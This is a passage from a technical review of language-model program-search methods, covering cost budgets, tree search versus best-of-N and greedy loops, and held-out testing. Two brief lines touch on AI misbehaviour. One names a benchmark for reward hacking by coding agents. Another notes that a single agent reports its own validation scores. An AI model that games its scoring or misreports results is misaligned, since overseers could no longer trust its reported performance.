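FunSearch could use a million samples because checking a set of points takes little computing. At 1.2 minutes each, a million hospital forecasting programs would take more than two years on one processor. A million zebrafish programs would take about 366 years on one GPU. Sample counts are only a partial measure of efficiency, though, because FunSearch was aimed at beating mathematical records, while ERA often started from crude scripts with plenty of room for improvement.

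### A stronger model or more programs

ERA's experiments mostly used Gemini 2.5 Flash. Aygün and colleagues found that the improvement from the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro was "only modest", and told Referee 3 that better models weren't worth the cost.

That conclusion depends on how much of the budget goes to the model. Let m be the model's cost per program, e the cost of running the program, and k the price of the stronger model as a multiple of the weaker one's. The stronger model saves money if it reaches the same score with fewer than this fraction of the programs:

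(m + e) / (k × m + e)

With the assumed prices, a model ten times as expensive would have to cut the number of programs by 90% to pay for itself on the hospital forecasts, but by only 24% on the zebrafish task. It therefore makes sense to use a cheap model when evaluations are fast and a strong one when they are slow.

The gain from a stronger model also varies by task. Aygün and colleagues later ran ERA for 128 programs with several newer models and reported the best of three runs. On flu forecasting, Gemini 3 Flash reached an error of 84.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 60.6, a gap far larger than the usual variation of about 1. On batch integration, they scored 0.663 and 0.677, a gap close to the usual variation of about 0.01.

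#### LEVI

A search can also use both large and small models. Tanveer (2026) argues in *LEVI* that program searches rely on expensive models mainly because they use them badly. Most rewrites are small, such as changing a constant or a data structure, and a small model can handle them.

LEVI first asks a model for a series of starting programs, each of which must differ from the ones before, and keeps even the weak ones. An archive then sorts programs into 50 cells by features such as code length, number of loops or scores on individual test cases, and keeps only the best program in each cell. If the small model produces near-copies, they land in an occupied cell, and LEVI discards any that don't improve on the program there.

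Small models such as Qwen3-30B-A3B make about 90% of the rewrites, each a single targeted edit to one program. At fixed intervals, or when progress stalls, Gemini 3 Flash receives the best programs from several distant parts of the archive, along with a prompt to write one that belongs to none of their families.

Tanveer tested LEVI on seven computer-systems problems from the Berkeley suite, and it had the best score on six. For the six problems other than transaction scheduling, LEVI cost $4.50, against $15 to $30 for published runs of rival systems with GPT-5 or Gemini 3.0 Pro. For transaction scheduling, it cost $12.50 against $20. Tanveer took the rivals' scores from earlier papers instead of rerunning them, so the comparison doesn't separate the effects of model, budget and search method.

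A second test is more informative because every system used the same small model and 750 evaluations, with three runs each. On transaction scheduling, LEVI scored 67.6, OpenEvolve 59.9 and GEPA 54.4. The varied starting programs mattered most. In a separate set of runs, LEVI's score fell from 68.3 to 62.8 without them, and on the spot-instance problem LEVI barely improved on the original program.

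The larger model was useful only on some problems. With $0.50 to spend per run, Tanveer compared LEVI with a version that used only the small model:

| Problem | Small model only | With the larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Transaction scheduling | 67.4 | 64.7 |
| Spot instances | about 50 to 52 | about 50 to 52 |
| Balancing experts across processors | 57.2 | 63.9 |

One type of algorithm dominated transaction scheduling, so small edits were enough. On the expert-balancing task, the small model kept refining programs with the same structure, while the larger one found new types of algorithm.

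Tanveer acknowledges that this approach can need more evaluations, which makes it less attractive when each one takes hours. *Squeeze Evolve*, another 2026 system, similarly divides work between strong and cheap models, but for searches with no outside check on their answers.

LEVI also reduces the number of evaluations when scoring a candidate means running it on many examples. It first tests a few varied candidates on all the examples, then picks a smaller set that ranks those candidates in nearly the same order. It favours examples that separate good candidates from bad ones and avoids examples that repeat each other. Tanveer used this method to optimise prompts instead of programs. Across four benchmarks, LEVI averaged 2,191 runs and a score of 62.0, while GEPA averaged 4,985 runs and a score of 61.3.

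### Searches with only ten evaluations

If each evaluation is a long training run, a search can write far more programs than it can score. Yu and colleagues designed BRAPO for this case. They argue that most searches learn which programs do well but store their explanations as text that no experiment checks. These searches still use the explanations to choose what to try next. BRAPO turns the explanations into numerical forecasts that it then tests.

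The search uses two kinds of test. A formal evaluation gives the real score, and each search gets ten, including one for the starting program. A pilot experiment is a scaled-down version, with fewer test cases, less computing or a smaller model. Pilots have their own budget and don't count towards the ten.

After the starting program has its score, each round has six steps.

1. Several copies of a language model, called researchers, each state a hypothesis about what limits the best program so far and name a measurement that would refute it. They also propose ideas to try. None of them sees the others' answers until all are in.
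2. Each hypothesis comes with forecasts of every idea's pilot score and of the formal score of a program built on it. Ordinary software, called the host, freezes these forecasts before any code runs.
3. The host chooses which ideas to pilot. It reserves some pilots for ideas on which the hypotheses disagree, some for ideas with a large expected gain, and some for ideas unlike anything chosen so far.
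4. After the pilots, the host raises the weight of hypotheses that forecast the results well and lowers the others.
5. The researchers see the results, revise or replace their hypotheses, and each propose a program. Every researcher then forecasts the formal score of every proposed program.
6. The host runs a formal evaluation on the program with the largest expected improvement. The forecasts and results go into a record that the researchers read in the next round.

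Step 4 reweights the hypotheses by Bayes' rule, so each hypothesis's new weight is proportional to its old weight times the probability it assigned to the observed results. The host also reserves some weight for explanations that nobody has stated, and this reserve spreads its probability over a wider range of outcomes than any hypothesis does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that hypotheses A and B start at 0.45 each and the reserve at 0.10. The observed pilot result had a probability of 0.6 under A, 0.1 under B and 0.2 under the reserve. The products are 0.27, 0.045 and 0.02, so the new weights are about 0.81 for A, 0.13 for B and 0.06 for the reserve. If a result is unlikely under both hypotheses, the reserve gains weight, a sign that the true explanation is missing.

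Expected improvement, used in step 6, counts only gains over the best score so far. Suppose the best score is 0.70. One program will almost certainly score 0.72, so its expected improvement is 0.02. Another has a 20% chance of scoring 0.90 and will otherwise score 0.65. Its average score is 0.70, but its expected improvement is 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.04, so the host picks it. A failed attempt uses one evaluation but doesn't lower the best score.

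#### Results

Yu and colleagues tested BRAPO on route planning, MaxSAT (choosing true-or-false values that satisfy as many logical conditions as possible), training a simulated robot to run, and training a small language model on Wikipedia text. They compared it with Sakana AI's *ShinkaEvolve*, which the company presents as a sample-efficient alternative to AlphaEvolve, and with AdaEvolve, which adjusts how much it explores according to recent progress. Every system used the same language model and ran three times per task. The table shows average results on two of the tasks after ten formal evaluations.

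| System | MaxSAT (higher is better) | Language model, bits per byte (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| ShinkaEvolve | 0.617 | 1.628 |
| AdaEvolve | 0.617 | 1.599 |
| BRAPO without hypotheses or pilots | 0.771 | 1.606 |
| BRAPO | 0.815 | 1.548 |

BRAPO had the best average on all four tasks. On every task except the robot task, it needed at most three formal evaluations to beat the results the other two methods reached with ten. On the robot task, the hypotheses and pilots raised its score from 88.8 to 93.5, on a scale where 100 is the result of a standard training method.

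The hypotheses and pilots account for only part of BRAPO's lead on MaxSAT, but all of it on the language model. On MaxSAT, the version without them already beat the rivals by 0.154, and adding them gained another 0.044, which is less than the variation between BRAPO's own three runs. On the language model, the version without them did no better than AdaEvolve.

The pilots also gave BRAPO compute that the other systems didn't have. Counting only formal evaluations is reasonable if pilots use very little of it, but the result doesn't show that testing hypotheses beats simpler uses of the same pilots. A useful control would use the pilots to screen finished programs and send the best one to formal evaluation.

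Yu and colleagues also checked whether the forecasts improved. For 51 formal evaluations, they compared the forecast made before the pilots with the one used to select the program. The later forecast gained 0.65 bits on average, which means it gave the actual result roughly 1.6 times as much probability. The 95% interval runs from 0.21 to 1.06 bits, so the gain is unlikely to be chance. But they made the earlier forecast before anyone had written the program, so some of the improvement may come from seeing the finished code instead of from better hypotheses.

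### Choosing, extending and stopping a run

None of these papers tests a complete procedure for setting a budget. The following steps are inferred from their results and from ERA's published trees.

1. Run about 20 programs and measure the average tokens and minutes. Score the best one several times with different random starting values to see how much its score varies by chance.
2. Compare the model's cost with the machine's. If the machine takes most of the money, use a strong model. If the model does, give most rewrites to a cheap one.
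3. Start with a limit of about 300 programs if the budget allows, and keep enough money for a second search and for testing the winner on held-out data. If the budget covers only a few dozen evaluations, use pilots, forecasts or a cheap judge like SIFT's to choose which programs to run.
4. After 300 programs, continue until the search has run twice as long as it took to reach its last real gain. A real gain is one larger than the chance variation measured in step 1.
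5. When the search stops, read the leading programs and their logs. Then change the prompt, the research idea, the score or the model, and start a new search from the best program.
6. Finish when two or three searches with different prompts or models end at about the same score, or when the next block of programs costs more than a likely gain is worth. At the assumed prices, another 300 programs cost about $8 for the hospital forecasts and $500 for the zebrafish task.

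The rule in step 4 comes from looking at the curves of ERA's searches, so ERA's trees can illustrate the rule but can't test it. In the integrals search, counting gains of at least 0.05, the rule would have let the run continue from the gain at program 361 to program 722, just long enough to reach the jump at program 687. Without the minimum of 300 programs, it would have stopped the run within the first 20 programs, when the best score was no better than −16.4. On the satellite images, counting gains of at least 0.005, the rule would have stopped the run at program 346 with a score of 0.804 instead of 0.815, and saved about 180 hours of GPU time.

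## Comparing tree search with simpler methods at equal cost

Money spent on a tree search could instead buy more independent drafts, a longer chain of edits or a few extra hours for a single coding agent. A tree search is worth building only if it beats these alternatives on the same budget. Few studies test this directly, and most of those that do appeared in 2026.

### What a fair test needs

A fair test changes only how the search picks its next starting point. Every method gets the same model, problem description, advice and scoring code. If the tree search prompt includes a research idea and the best-of-N prompt doesn't, the difference in results mostly reflects the effect of that idea.

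An evaluation of tree search should compare it with at least four other methods: best-of-N, greedy search, an evolving population of programs like AlphaEvolve's, and a chain that always rewrites the latest program, as people do when they keep asking a chatbot to improve its code.

Most of these loops take little work to build. *SpecBench* (2026), a benchmark for reward hacking by coding agents, runs the same agent in three of them: AIDE's tree, a plain chain, and a chain that keeps the version with the best public validation score.

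Whether two methods cost the same depends on what is counted. ERA's prompts for the hospital forecasts include the chosen program, which takes up about 3,400 of the 9,600 prompt tokens. Best-of-N doesn't need it. At the prices assumed for the budget estimates, leaving it out would make each program about 12% cheaper, so best-of-N could generate roughly 146 programs for the price of 128 from ERA. This is a small handicap for ERA, but running time can be a larger one on slow tasks if the search drifts towards programs that take longer to train.

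Most papers give too little weight to the number of repeated runs. If two methods differ by δ on average and single runs have a standard deviation of σ, a common rule of thumb is that each method needs about 16 × (σ/δ)² runs for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. ERA's batch integration scores typically vary by about 0.01 from run to run, so two or three runs of each method are enough to detect a gap of 0.03, but a gap of 0.01 needs about 16.

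Few studies have enough compute to repeat slow tasks many times. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) notes that published results on MLE-Bench rarely use more than three runs, and that the winning margin can be smaller than the variation between runs. Three 24-hour runs on each of the 75 contests take 5,400 hours of GPU time.

Tuning effort should also be equal, and it almost never is. Researchers spend months on their own system and an afternoon on the rival's.

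### ERA against best-of-N

ERA's first comparison uses the 16 Kaggle Playground competitions from 2023. Aygün and colleagues report that ERA without advice reached a substantially higher average leaderboard percentile than a single model call or the best of 1,000 calls, and that it also outperformed AIDE. The best-of-1,000 baseline probably had at least as many attempts as ERA, since the team told the referees that it generally capped its searches at 300 to 1,000 programs.

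The team had tuned ERA on the same 16 competitions, while AIDE had not been tuned on them, so some of ERA's lead over AIDE may come from fitting the design to these contests. This matters less for the comparison with best-of-N, which has almost nothing to tune.

The second comparison is on two scientific tasks, with 128 programs for each method. The tasks are batch integration, where higher scores are better, and flu forecasting, where the score is an error, so lower is better. Each figure is the best of three runs.

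| Model | Batch integration, best-of-128 | Batch integration, ERA | ERA's gain | Flu error, best-of-128 | Flu error, ERA | Error removed by ERA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 3 | 0.613 | 0.639 | 0.026 | 95.7 | 87.2 | 9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.631 | 0.663 | 0.032 | 106.6 | 84.1 | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.650 | 0.664 | 0.014 | 82.6 | 69.6 | 16% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.668 | 0.677 | 0.009 | 78.1 | 60.6 | 22% |
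| GPT-5 | 0.674 | 0.655 | −0.019 | 84.9 | 69.1 | 19% |

ERA won nine of the ten comparisons. On flu forecasting, it won with every model by 8 to 23 points, while scores typically vary by about one point between runs. This is strong evidence that feeding scores and logs back to the model works better than asking it the same question 128 times.

The gap narrows with stronger models on batch integration but not on flu forecasting. On batch integration, ERA's gain shrinks from about 0.03 for the two models with the lowest best-of-128 scores to 0.009 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is about the size of the usual variation. With GPT-5, ERA did worse than best-of-128. Aygün and colleagues explain that GPT-5 already does well enough on this task in one attempt that the difference between the methods is unimportant, and they expect other tasks to saturate too as models improve. GPT-5's results also vary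 much more from run to run, so part of the loss may be chance. On flu forecasting, the strongest model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, gained the most from search.

In the same table, switching to a better model helped more than adding search. Gemini 3.1 Pro without search beat Gemini 3 Flash with search on both tasks, though only by 0.005 on batch integration.

The table may understate what a full search gains, because ERA's normal searches on batch integration run to 500 programs, and a limit of 128 gives later programs less chance to build on earlier ones. But the table reports validation scores. On flu forecasting, ERA probably used the same data to guide its search, as it did for COVID, and that may inflate its scores. This is less of a concern for batch integration, where a search picks its best program on a separate sample of cells.

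Best-of-N is also the only other method in the table. Any method that shows the model its earlier results, even a ten-line greedy loop, could have the same advantage over best-of-N, so these figures are evidence that feedback helps but provide little evidence about ERA's formula.

### What the referees asked for

The table exists because of pressure during peer review. In the *Peer Review File*, Referee 5 insisted that baselines use the same resources as the method where possible, and asked for best-of-N with the same amount of computation. The referee also wanted best-of-N to be tested with the human advice that ERA received, since otherwise nobody could attribute ERA's success to the algorithm. If ERA were only marginally better, the referee wrote, it would be unclear why anyone should use the more complicated system.

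In February 2026 the authors replied that they had already made these comparisons extensively, with and without human advice. The advice was their summary of winning solutions from a public archive of Kaggle code. They described ERA's advantage as significant but gave no numbers.

The numbers came on 30 April, after a discussion with the journal's editor about comparing best-of-N with tree search. The new table then covered Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the authors promised to add more models before publication. The published table covers five models but no longer includes Gemini 2.5 Flash, which produced the paper's main scientific results, so readers can't see how much of those results best-of-N would have matched. The file contains no referee comments on the table, which arrived after the last round of reports.

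#### The missing greedy runs

Referee 7 suggested using ERA's existing trees to replay a search that always rewrites the newest or the best program, but the authors didn't report such a replay. It could settle only part of the question, because it has to stop as soon as the greedy rule calls for a rewrite that ERA never requested. Nobody knows how that program would have scored. New runs would be better, and they would be cheap on the fast tasks. At the assumed prices, three greedy searches of 500 programs on the hospital forecasts would cost about $42.

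In Aygün and colleagues' paper, AIDE is the closest baseline to a greedy search, but it uses its own prompts. They attribute ERA's better results to its diverse tree of candidates, which lets it go back when one line of rewrites stops improving. But AIDE also keeps all its scripts in a tree, so the difference could come from the selection rule, the prompts or the months of tuning, and the experiment can't separate them.

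Referee 1 objected more broadly to the Kaggle baselines. The referee called the single call and best-of-1,000 weak and AIDE outdated, and named Agent K, MLZero and AutoKaggle as newer systems. The authors considered MLZero's and AutoKaggle's results weaker than their own. They called Agent K "much more impressive" and its results similar to theirs, but left a contest-by-contest comparison for later. They also said the paper omits their best Kaggle results, which combine several programs from a search and use examples from related competitions.

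#### Two statements about AlphaEvolve

Referee 5 suggested testing ERA on problems that AlphaEvolve had already worked on, such as mathematical constructions and job scheduling, but the authors ran no such test for the paper. In their letter of February 2026, they made only the general claims that internal tests found the systems "largely similar" and that tree search is more sample-efficient. They told Referee 5 that both teams' preliminary results supported the claim of similarity.

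Both claims could be true if the two systems end at similar scores but ERA gets there with fewer programs. Plotting each system's best score against the number of programs, on the same task, would show whether this happens. But if ERA needs fewer programs, it should also be ahead whenever the budget runs out before the scores level off, which is hard to reconcile with the description "largely similar".

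The first claim has better support because it describes tests that the authors say they ran, and it goes against their interest in presenting a superior method. In the second, the authors only agreed with a suggestion from Referee 7, and they hedged immediately. For practical purposes, ERA's advantage over AlphaEvolve is unproven. The authors said they had added a sentence to the paper about the need for more research on how the two methods compare, but the published discussion doesn't include it.

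### Changing only the search rule

In 2025, Toledo and colleagues, who built the AIRA system, ran an early experiment of this kind on MLE-Bench. They tested greedy search, Monte Carlo tree search and evolutionary search, each with different sets of prompts for drafting, debugging and improving programs. According to the summary in *ScienceFlow* (2026), the more advanced search methods brought only marginal benefits with AIDE's prompts, and the analysis pointed to the prompts as a key bottleneck. Brilliantov and colleagues similarly conclude from the same work that performance improves when researchers design the search method and the prompts together.

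This is consistent with ERA's Kaggle results, which improved substantially with better advice in the prompt. No published experiment shows a similar improvement from changing the formula.

#### Four rules with coding agents

Brilliantov and colleagues repeated the test with a stronger unit of work, making each node of the tree a whole coding-agent session. The agent can read the data, run code and fix its own errors before it submits one solution with a written description. They used the open model GLM 5.2 on 29 MLE-Bench contests, with 24 hours and one GPU per run. They compared a chain, greedy search, best-of-N and an upper confidence bound with scores converted to ranks, as in ERA.

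No rule was significantly better than another in the share of contests where its solution would have won a Kaggle medal or in average percentile among human entrants. The largest gap was the upper confidence bound's lead of 2.7 percentile points over best-of-N. The 95% interval for that gap is −1.4 to 6.6, so a real lead of five points is also consistent with the data.

Best-of-N started well but slowed down later, which suggests that some contests need refinement after a certain point. It was also the worst method at identifying its best solution. The solution with the best validation score fell 6.8 percentile points short of the best one it produced.

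The result applies only partly to ERA, which makes hundreds or thousands of selection choices. A single session in this study could last up to six hours, so a 24-hour run may have contained only a handful of nodes, too few for selection rules to differ much.

#### Six agents with the same model

*FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) allowed more steps. It gave six research agents the same model, GPT-5.4, and the same code editor, and let each run 100 experiments on 18 machine-learning research tasks, three times per task. Each agent kept its own prompts and memory, so the comparison does not isolate the search rule. The score is the improvement over the starting code on held-out test data, as a fraction of the metric's full range.

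After seeing the results, the researchers built a seventh agent, AdaptiveSearch, which starts with greedy search. When the best score hasn't improved for a set number of steps, it starts several branches from its best programs so far and works on them in turn. An agent's win rate is the share of tasks on which it beat another agent, averaged over all the other agents.

| Agent | Search rule | Average improvement | Win rate |
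|---|---|---|---|
| AdaptiveSearch | Greedy until progress stalls, then several branches | 0.208 | 58.6% |
| AI Scientist v2 | Best-first tree search in four stages, with a journal | 0.193 | 56.2% |
| Autoresearch | Greedy, undoes any change that doesn't help | 0.192 | 56.2% |
| AIDE | Improves the best program or debugs a failed one | 0.178 | 49.4% |
| OpenEvolve | Evolving population | 0.151 | 52.8% |
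| AI Scientist v1 | Separate chains from a list of ideas | 0.132 | 40.4% |
| AIRA | Monte Carlo tree search | 0.132 | 28.4% |

The simplest agent, Autoresearch, tied with one of the most elaborate. The only agent with textbook Monte Carlo tree search tied for last place on average improvement and had the lowest win rate. Zou and colleagues attribute the first tie to the type of task. Autoresearch's greedy search collects gains quickly when small edits often help, but it gets stuck when most edits fail, because it discards every version that isn't an immediate improvement. When they divided the tasks by how often edits helped, Autoresearch came first on the easier group and sixth on the harder one.

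This explanation is plausible, but they divided the tasks after seeing the results and tested AdaptiveSearch on the same 18 tasks that suggested it. Its lead of 0.015 is also small compared with the variation between runs. On the continual-learning task, AI Scientist v2 averaged 0.349 over three runs with a standard deviation of 0.339, and an error of that size there would shift its average over all 18 tasks by 0.019.

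The earlier paper *FML-bench* (2025), about an eight-task benchmark of the same name, concluded that agents that explored broadly did better and that diverse solutions were associated with larger gains. In the 2026 study, an agent's result had no measurable relationship with the number of distinct kinds of solution it tried, but it was related to improving early and to moving far from the starting code in a consistent direction.

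#### Evidence for the tree

The clearest gain from a tree in a controlled test comes from protein design, where the search improves a protein structure. *Evaluator-in-the-Loop Monte Carlo Tree Search via LLM Agents for Motif Scaffolding* (2026) compares a greedy search with a tree search called ELMS on 57 tasks. The goal in each task is to design a protein that holds a given fragment in place. Both searches have the same inputs, evaluator and permitted changes. The only difference is that ELMS keeps the alternatives it has tried and uses their results to decide where to search next.

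| Evaluations per task | Tasks solved by greedy search | Tasks solved by tree search |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 27 | 32 |
| 20 | 34 | 36 |
| 100 | 36 | 50 |

When the budget grew from 20 evaluations to 100, greedy search solved only two more tasks, while tree search solved 14 more. The two methods performed almost equally at 20 evaluations, so a null result from a short run may not hold at a larger budget.

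This comparison may favour tree search more than one on code would. Greedy search gets stuck when the list of permitted changes offers no useful move from its current design. In a search over code, a language model can always write a new version of the program, so greedy search can continue.

For code, the main evidence for tree search comes from MARS. Chen and colleagues compared three search rules in MARS on 22 MLE-Bench contests: greedy search, plain Monte Carlo tree search, and their own version, which penalises slow programs. They report that their version was consistently better over time. They claim the experiment shows a benefit from accounting for running time, which a greedy rule could also do.

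AIDE and AIRA-dojo, the software behind AIRA, were also run on all 75 contests with the same models and hardware as MARS. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, AIDE won medals in 23.1% of its runs, AIRA-dojo in 24.4% and MARS in 43.1%. With Gemini 3 Pro, the figures were 32.4%, 37.8% and 56.0%. Switching to Gemini 3 Pro raised every system's medal rate by 9 to 13 points, while AIDE and AIRA-dojo were never more than 5.4 points apart, which is within about one and a half standard errors. MARS's lead is real, but it reflects the combined effect of its modules, memory and search rule.

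Chen and colleagues also compared results by cost, which few studies do. A 4-hour MARS run cost $9.60 and won medals 28.4% of the time, while a 24-hour AIRA-dojo run cost $39 and won them 24.4% of the time.

Simple rules have also performed well against evolving populations on code-optimisation problems. Yu and colleagues beat two evolutionary systems on MaxSAT with the version of BRAPO without hypotheses or pilots, which always modifies the best program so far. But this version also predicts which of several candidates deserves a formal evaluation, and it writes more candidates than it evaluates, so the systems had equal budgets only in formal evaluations.

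### One agent, one long session

All these searches rely on an outer program to decide what the model does next. That made sense when a model could only return text, since something else had to run the code and report errors. Current models can run code and read the errors themselves for hours at a time.

Brilliantov and colleagues tested whether the outer program still helps. Their agent, Malena, is a single coding session that lasts the full 24 hours. It has a shell and tools for submitting solutions, checking the remaining time and hardware, and running jobs in the background. When the model ends its turn, the software sends it a short message to keep working. The agent sees no test scores and decides for itself when to refine, when to start again and what to write down.

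On the 29 contests, Malena had the highest medal rate, significantly above all four search rules, although the interval for its smallest lead went as low as 0.4 points. Its average percentile was not significantly different from those of the greedy rule and the upper confidence bound. It was also the best at choosing among its own solutions, losing 1.9 percentile points in the choice, compared with 6.8 for best-of-N. Brilliantov and colleagues think this is because one session uses the same validation code throughout, so its scores stay comparable.

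They then compared Malena with four published systems on 30 MLE-Bench contests, giving every system the same model, hardware and time. Two of the four, MLEvolve and Arbor, keep an explicit tree. With GLM 5.2, Malena won medals in 62.5% of the contests and the best of the others in 47.1%. Across all the models they tried, no system had a significantly higher medal rate than Malena. On NatureBench, a set of 40 open research tasks, they measured how often the best solution beat the published state of the art:

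| Model | Malena | AiScientist | MLEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.2 | 21.7% | 17.5% | 10.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 26.7% | 27.1% | 11.7% |

AiScientist, which coordinates several agent sessions and is unrelated to AI Scientist v2, performed about as well as Malena. MLEvolve, in which each node is a single model reply, did about half as well.

The session logs help explain this. Malena usually built one general pipeline and spent the rest of its time testing changes to it, reusing trained models and data-loading code. It still tried unusual techniques about as often as MLEvolve did, and near the end it moved towards safer gains such as combining models. In effect, the agent ran its own search without being given a formula. Running three Malena sessions at once on the same machine didn't significantly improve the final result.

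#### Where an outer search may still pay

Malena costs more to run than AiScientist because each turn resends the whole conversation so far. With GLM 5.2, the model bill was $12.12 per run for Malena and $1.95 for AiScientist. A day on the GPU costs between $24 and $85, so Malena's total cost was about 12% to 39% higher. The test matched time and hardware, and matching total cost instead would have slightly reduced Malena's advantage.

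The result also differed with a weaker model, Gemma 4 31B. MLEvolve had the better average, though the intervals overlapped. Brilliantov and colleagues conclude that weaker models still benefit from a hand-designed workflow. This matters for methods like LEVI, which run thousands of cheap rewrites with a small model.

Their tasks also have slow evaluations, so each run includes relatively few experiments. ERA's hospital forecasting search tried 2,000 programs, and the model's replies alone came to about 6.8 million tokens, several times the capacity of a million-token context window. A single agent could write less by editing files and keeping notes on disk, but none of these comparisons tests such an agent on a task with thousands of quick evaluations. An outer search is also easy to spread over many machines, and the model does not control the scoring code, whereas Malena reports its own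 validation scores.

For slow machine-learning tasks with a strong model, tree search now has to be shown to beat simpler methods. A team starting such a project should first run one long agent session and build a search around the model only if that session stalls. For programs that can be scored quickly with little compute, tree search needs to beat a greedy loop, and ERA's published results do not yet include that comparison.

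## Checking the winning program on unseen data

In tree search, a greedy loop or a single long agent session, the last step is to pick the program with the best score. That score usually overstates how good the program is, because a program reaches the top of a long list partly by luck. The winner therefore needs another test on held-out data, which no step of the search has used.

### Why the best score is too high

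Suppose a search writes 1,000 programs that would each classify 80% of cases correctly in the long run. The scoring code runs each program on 400 validation examples. By chance, some get more right than others, so the scores spread around 80% with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution lies about 3.2 standard deviations above the average, so the winner scores about 86.5%, but it will still average 80% on new examples.

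| Programs tried | Winner's luck, in standard deviations | Winner's score on 400 examples | Winner's score on 6,400 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| 100 | 2.5 | 85.0% | 81.3% |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 86.5% | 81.6% |

The amount of data affects how much the winning program's score is overstated more than the number of programs does. With 400 examples, going from 100 programs to 1,000 adds 1.5 points to the overstatement, while using 16 times as many examples cuts the overstatement to a quarter.

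Programs in a real search differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is real. If true quality has a standard deviation of τ, chance error has a standard deviation of σ, and both follow a normal distribution, then the share of the winner's lead over the average program that comes from luck is

σ² / (σ² + τ²)

When the two are equal, half the lead is luck. Late in a search, when most new programs are small variations on one design, τ is small and the share due to luck rises. But near-copies also tend to get the same examples wrong, so their scores differ less by chance. The calculation also leaves out feedback. The model sees scores and logs, so later programs can adapt to peculiarities of the validation examples.

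*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) measured how much validation scores overstated held-out performance for GEPA, one of the open-source search systems in the Berkeley comparison, on two text-classification tasks. With 16 validation examples, the chosen program's validation score on TREC exceeded its held-out score by 14 points in one set of runs and 20 in another. On Banking77 the gaps were 25 and 23 points, while held-out scores improved by only 1 to 3 points.

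Evaluating a program on a smaller validation set takes fewer model calls. With a budget of 2,250 calls, GEPA's pool held 91 programs when it used 16 examples and nine when it used 256. The smaller set made each score noisier and gave the search more programs to choose from. A formula in the study describes how the overstatement of the winner's score changes with the number of examples, the pool size and the budget. It doesn't predict how large the overstatement is, because GEPA has already used the same examples to decide which programs enter the pool.

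Validation scores sometimes stay close to held-out scores. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026), this happened on all eight datasets for which AI research agents developed training methods. The proposed explanation is that the agents mostly find strategies that can be described briefly. A second agent, with general knowledge of machine learning but no access to the validation data, can rebuild the program from such a description. A short description has little room for details about particular validation examples, so if the rebuilt program keeps the gain, the gain is probably real.

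The agents overfit when the prompts pushed them hard and gave them direct access to the validation data, and the rebuilt programs lost the advantage. The model's training data may also have included some of these public datasets. Testing on newly collected data would rule this out.

ERA's integration task, with 19 integrals and about 1,000 programs, has the proportions that make a held-out test most necessary.

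### Three sets of data

The standard protection is to divide the data into three parts before the search starts.

1. **Training data.** Each candidate program fits its parameters to this part and may use it as often as it likes.
2. **Validation data.** The scoring code uses this part to grade candidates, so it guides the search and picks the winner. People may also use it to decide when to stop, which prompt to keep and which of several searches to trust. Each of these choices makes the best validation score a little less reliable.
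3. **Test data.** The owner runs one finished program on this part and reports the result. If that result leads anyone to change the program or pick a different winner, the test data have become validation data, and a new claim needs new test data.

Chance errors in the test data don't affect which program is chosen, so the test score is as likely to be too low as too high. It can still be imprecise if the test set is small.

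The data must be split to match how people will use the program. If someone assigned weeks of hospital admissions to the three parts at random, a program could "forecast" one week from the weeks on either side of it. Forecasting programs therefore need a split by date, and a method for combining laboratories' data needs testing on whole datasets that the search never saw. Test results must also stay out of the logs, because the logs go into the prompt. The ERA team told Referee 5 in the *Peer Review File* that they had kept test results well away from the agents optimising the code.

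The satellite-image task separates search data from test data less clearly. Aygün and colleagues describe an 80/20 split into training and test images, with no separate validation set. If the 420 test images also guided the search, the published scores of 0.80 to 0.82 are the best of many attempts on those images. Luck in picking the winner can't explain the whole lead over the best earlier result, 0.762, because hundreds of programs in the published tree scored about 0.80. But the search could have adapted to the test images over time, which would make the true lead smaller.

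### Numerical integration

Aygün and colleagues built the numerical integration test from a standard reference book of integrals with known answers. Gemini converted the formulas into code and chose random parameter values, and people checked the results by hand. The team kept an integral only if the standard Python routine, quad(), missed the exact answer by more than its estimated error, and only if that estimate was at most 2% of the answer. This left 38 integrals. The team used a random half to guide the search and the other half for testing.

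The winning program solved 17 of the 19 test integrals to within 3%, while quad() failed on all 19. All the integrals have oscillating integrands and infinite ranges, so the positive and negative parts nearly cancel. The program cuts the infinite range into finite segments, integrates each with quad(), and adds the results using Euler's transformation, a method for summing slowly converging series.

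The sum 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + … shows how the transformation works. Its true value is 0.693, but the running total after six terms is 0.617. Averaging each pair of neighbouring totals, then repeating this on the results until one number is left, gives 0.694 from the same six terms.

The comparison with quad() is weak evidence of how much better the new program is in general, because Aygün and colleagues chose integrals on which quad() fails. A comparison with an existing method for oscillating integrals would be more informative, and they acknowledge that standard techniques exist. With only 19 test cases, a 95% interval for the new program's success rate runs from about 67% to 99%.

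The random split also put similar integrals in both halves. One formula appears in both, and another pair differs only by a sine in place of a cosine. The test is good evidence that the program handles this family of integrals, but weaker evidence that it handles other kinds.

The program always tries quad() first and switches method only if quad() reports a large error, returns an invalid number or crashes. Aygün and colleagues argue that it is therefore as accurate as quad() on ordinary integrals and could replace it. The design makes this plausible, but the published test doesn't include ordinary integrals, so a user should still run the program on a set of them.

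### Single-cell data

The single-cell result has the strongest separation between search and test data. For the search, Aygün and colleagues looked for datasets that resembled the public benchmark but weren't part of it. They wanted healthy human cells from at least seven donors, with at least ten cell types and two measurement techniques. They picked one by hand from the 22 candidates that remained.

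The researchers drew two separate samples of 20,000 cells from that dataset and used the first to guide the search. For each of the 11 starting methods, they ran three searches, took the best program from each, and used the second sample to choose among the three. They ran the chosen program on the benchmark's six datasets, with 1,747,937 cells in all, only after making this choice. Some of these cells come from mice, although the search had used only human cells.

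They also checked the rival methods for data leakage. One of them, scANVI, trains on the cell-type labels that the metrics use for scoring, so they treated it as a control and left it out of the comparison.

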